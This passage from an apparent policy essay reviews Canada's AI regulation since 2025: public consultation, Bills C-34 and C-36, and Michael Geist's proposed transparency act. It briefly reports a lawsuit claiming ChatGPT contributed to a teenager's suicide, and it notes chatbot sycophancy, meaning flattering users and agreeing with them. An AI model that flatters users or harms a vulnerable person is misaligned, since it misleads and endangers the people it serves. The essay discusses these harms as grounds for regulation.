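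Wider public participation could improve any of these laws but can't replace them. Joanna Redden and McKelvey, who study how governments use AI, wanted Ottawa to withdraw AIDA and consult the public meaningfully. They also complained that governments were bringing AI into public services with little consultation. People who deal with a benefits office or a hiring portal may notice failures that its designers miss. Lachman gives a similar reason for wanting developers to work with the people their products affect.

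Consultation can also become a reason to put off a decision. An article in Open Canada accuses Ottawa of a familiar pattern of "acknowledging harm while postponing action", and says young Canadians have already helped draw up a policy plan. A deadline for the resulting bill would answer much of that objection. AIDA's history suggests that skipping consultation doesn't save much time anyway.

### What Ottawa has done since 2025

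The government has mostly chosen to add narrower laws to existing ones. In October 2025 Solomon, the AI minister, still opposed a "one-size-fits-all" approach, according to iPhone in Canada's *ChatGPT in Ottawa’s Crosshairs as Privacy Bill Aims to Protect Children* (2025). But he was open to a right to delete deepfakes and to limits on children's access to chatbots. Two months earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to his death.

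Ottawa was also running a short public consultation, which it called a "national sprint". More than 6,500 Canadians had responded by late October. The government published the results on 3 February 2026. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives found that they included many of the concerns rights groups and academics had raised in an open letter, including bias, privacy and environmental harm. The centre doubted that the final strategy would deliver binding rules. According to The Logic, some members of the government's AI task force had already suggested putting safety rules into the coming bills on online harms and privacy instead.

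The government broadly took that route. It released a national AI strategy in June 2026, but the binding rules are in the bills. Bill C-34 would place the companies behind AI chatbots under a duty to act responsibly, according to insauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, an advocacy group, welcomed the bill but said its effectiveness would depend heavily on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, said Ottawa would have to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

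Tessari L'Allié's reservation recalls the argument over AIDA, and the regulator's power to set criteria for exemptions raises the same issue. But C-34 is clearer in one important respect, because the maker of a consumer chatbot can tell that the bill is about its product. A company with a credit-scoring tool could not tell that from AIDA as tabled.

Bill C-36 is the government's third attempt at privacy reform, after bills C-11 and C-27. Both C-34 and C-36 were still bills in September 2026, when Geist (2026) described their limits in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*. He argued that C-34's duty to label synthetic content would not fully solve the problem of identifying content that can mislead.

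Geist was responding to a government consultation on AI transparency that closed on 22 September. He proposed a separate act that would require three kinds of disclosure:

- companies' safety policies, including when they escalate a dangerous conversation
- the works that companies use to train their models
- annual figures on government and police demands for user data

The first of these is the most interesting after Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI would have had to publish its rule for contacting the police, and outsiders could have criticized it before anyone died. The rule might still have been a bad one. But the act would intrude less on users than a broad duty to report them, and the figures on police demands would show how often the state sought their data.

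An act like this is also much smaller than AIDA, so Parliament could probably pass it faster. It would do less for a job applicant rejected by an algorithm, because a chatbot company's escalation policy doesn't affect her case. C-36 is more relevant to her, but Geist thinks it is unlikely to make automated decisions more transparent before 2030, eight years after the government tabled AIDA.
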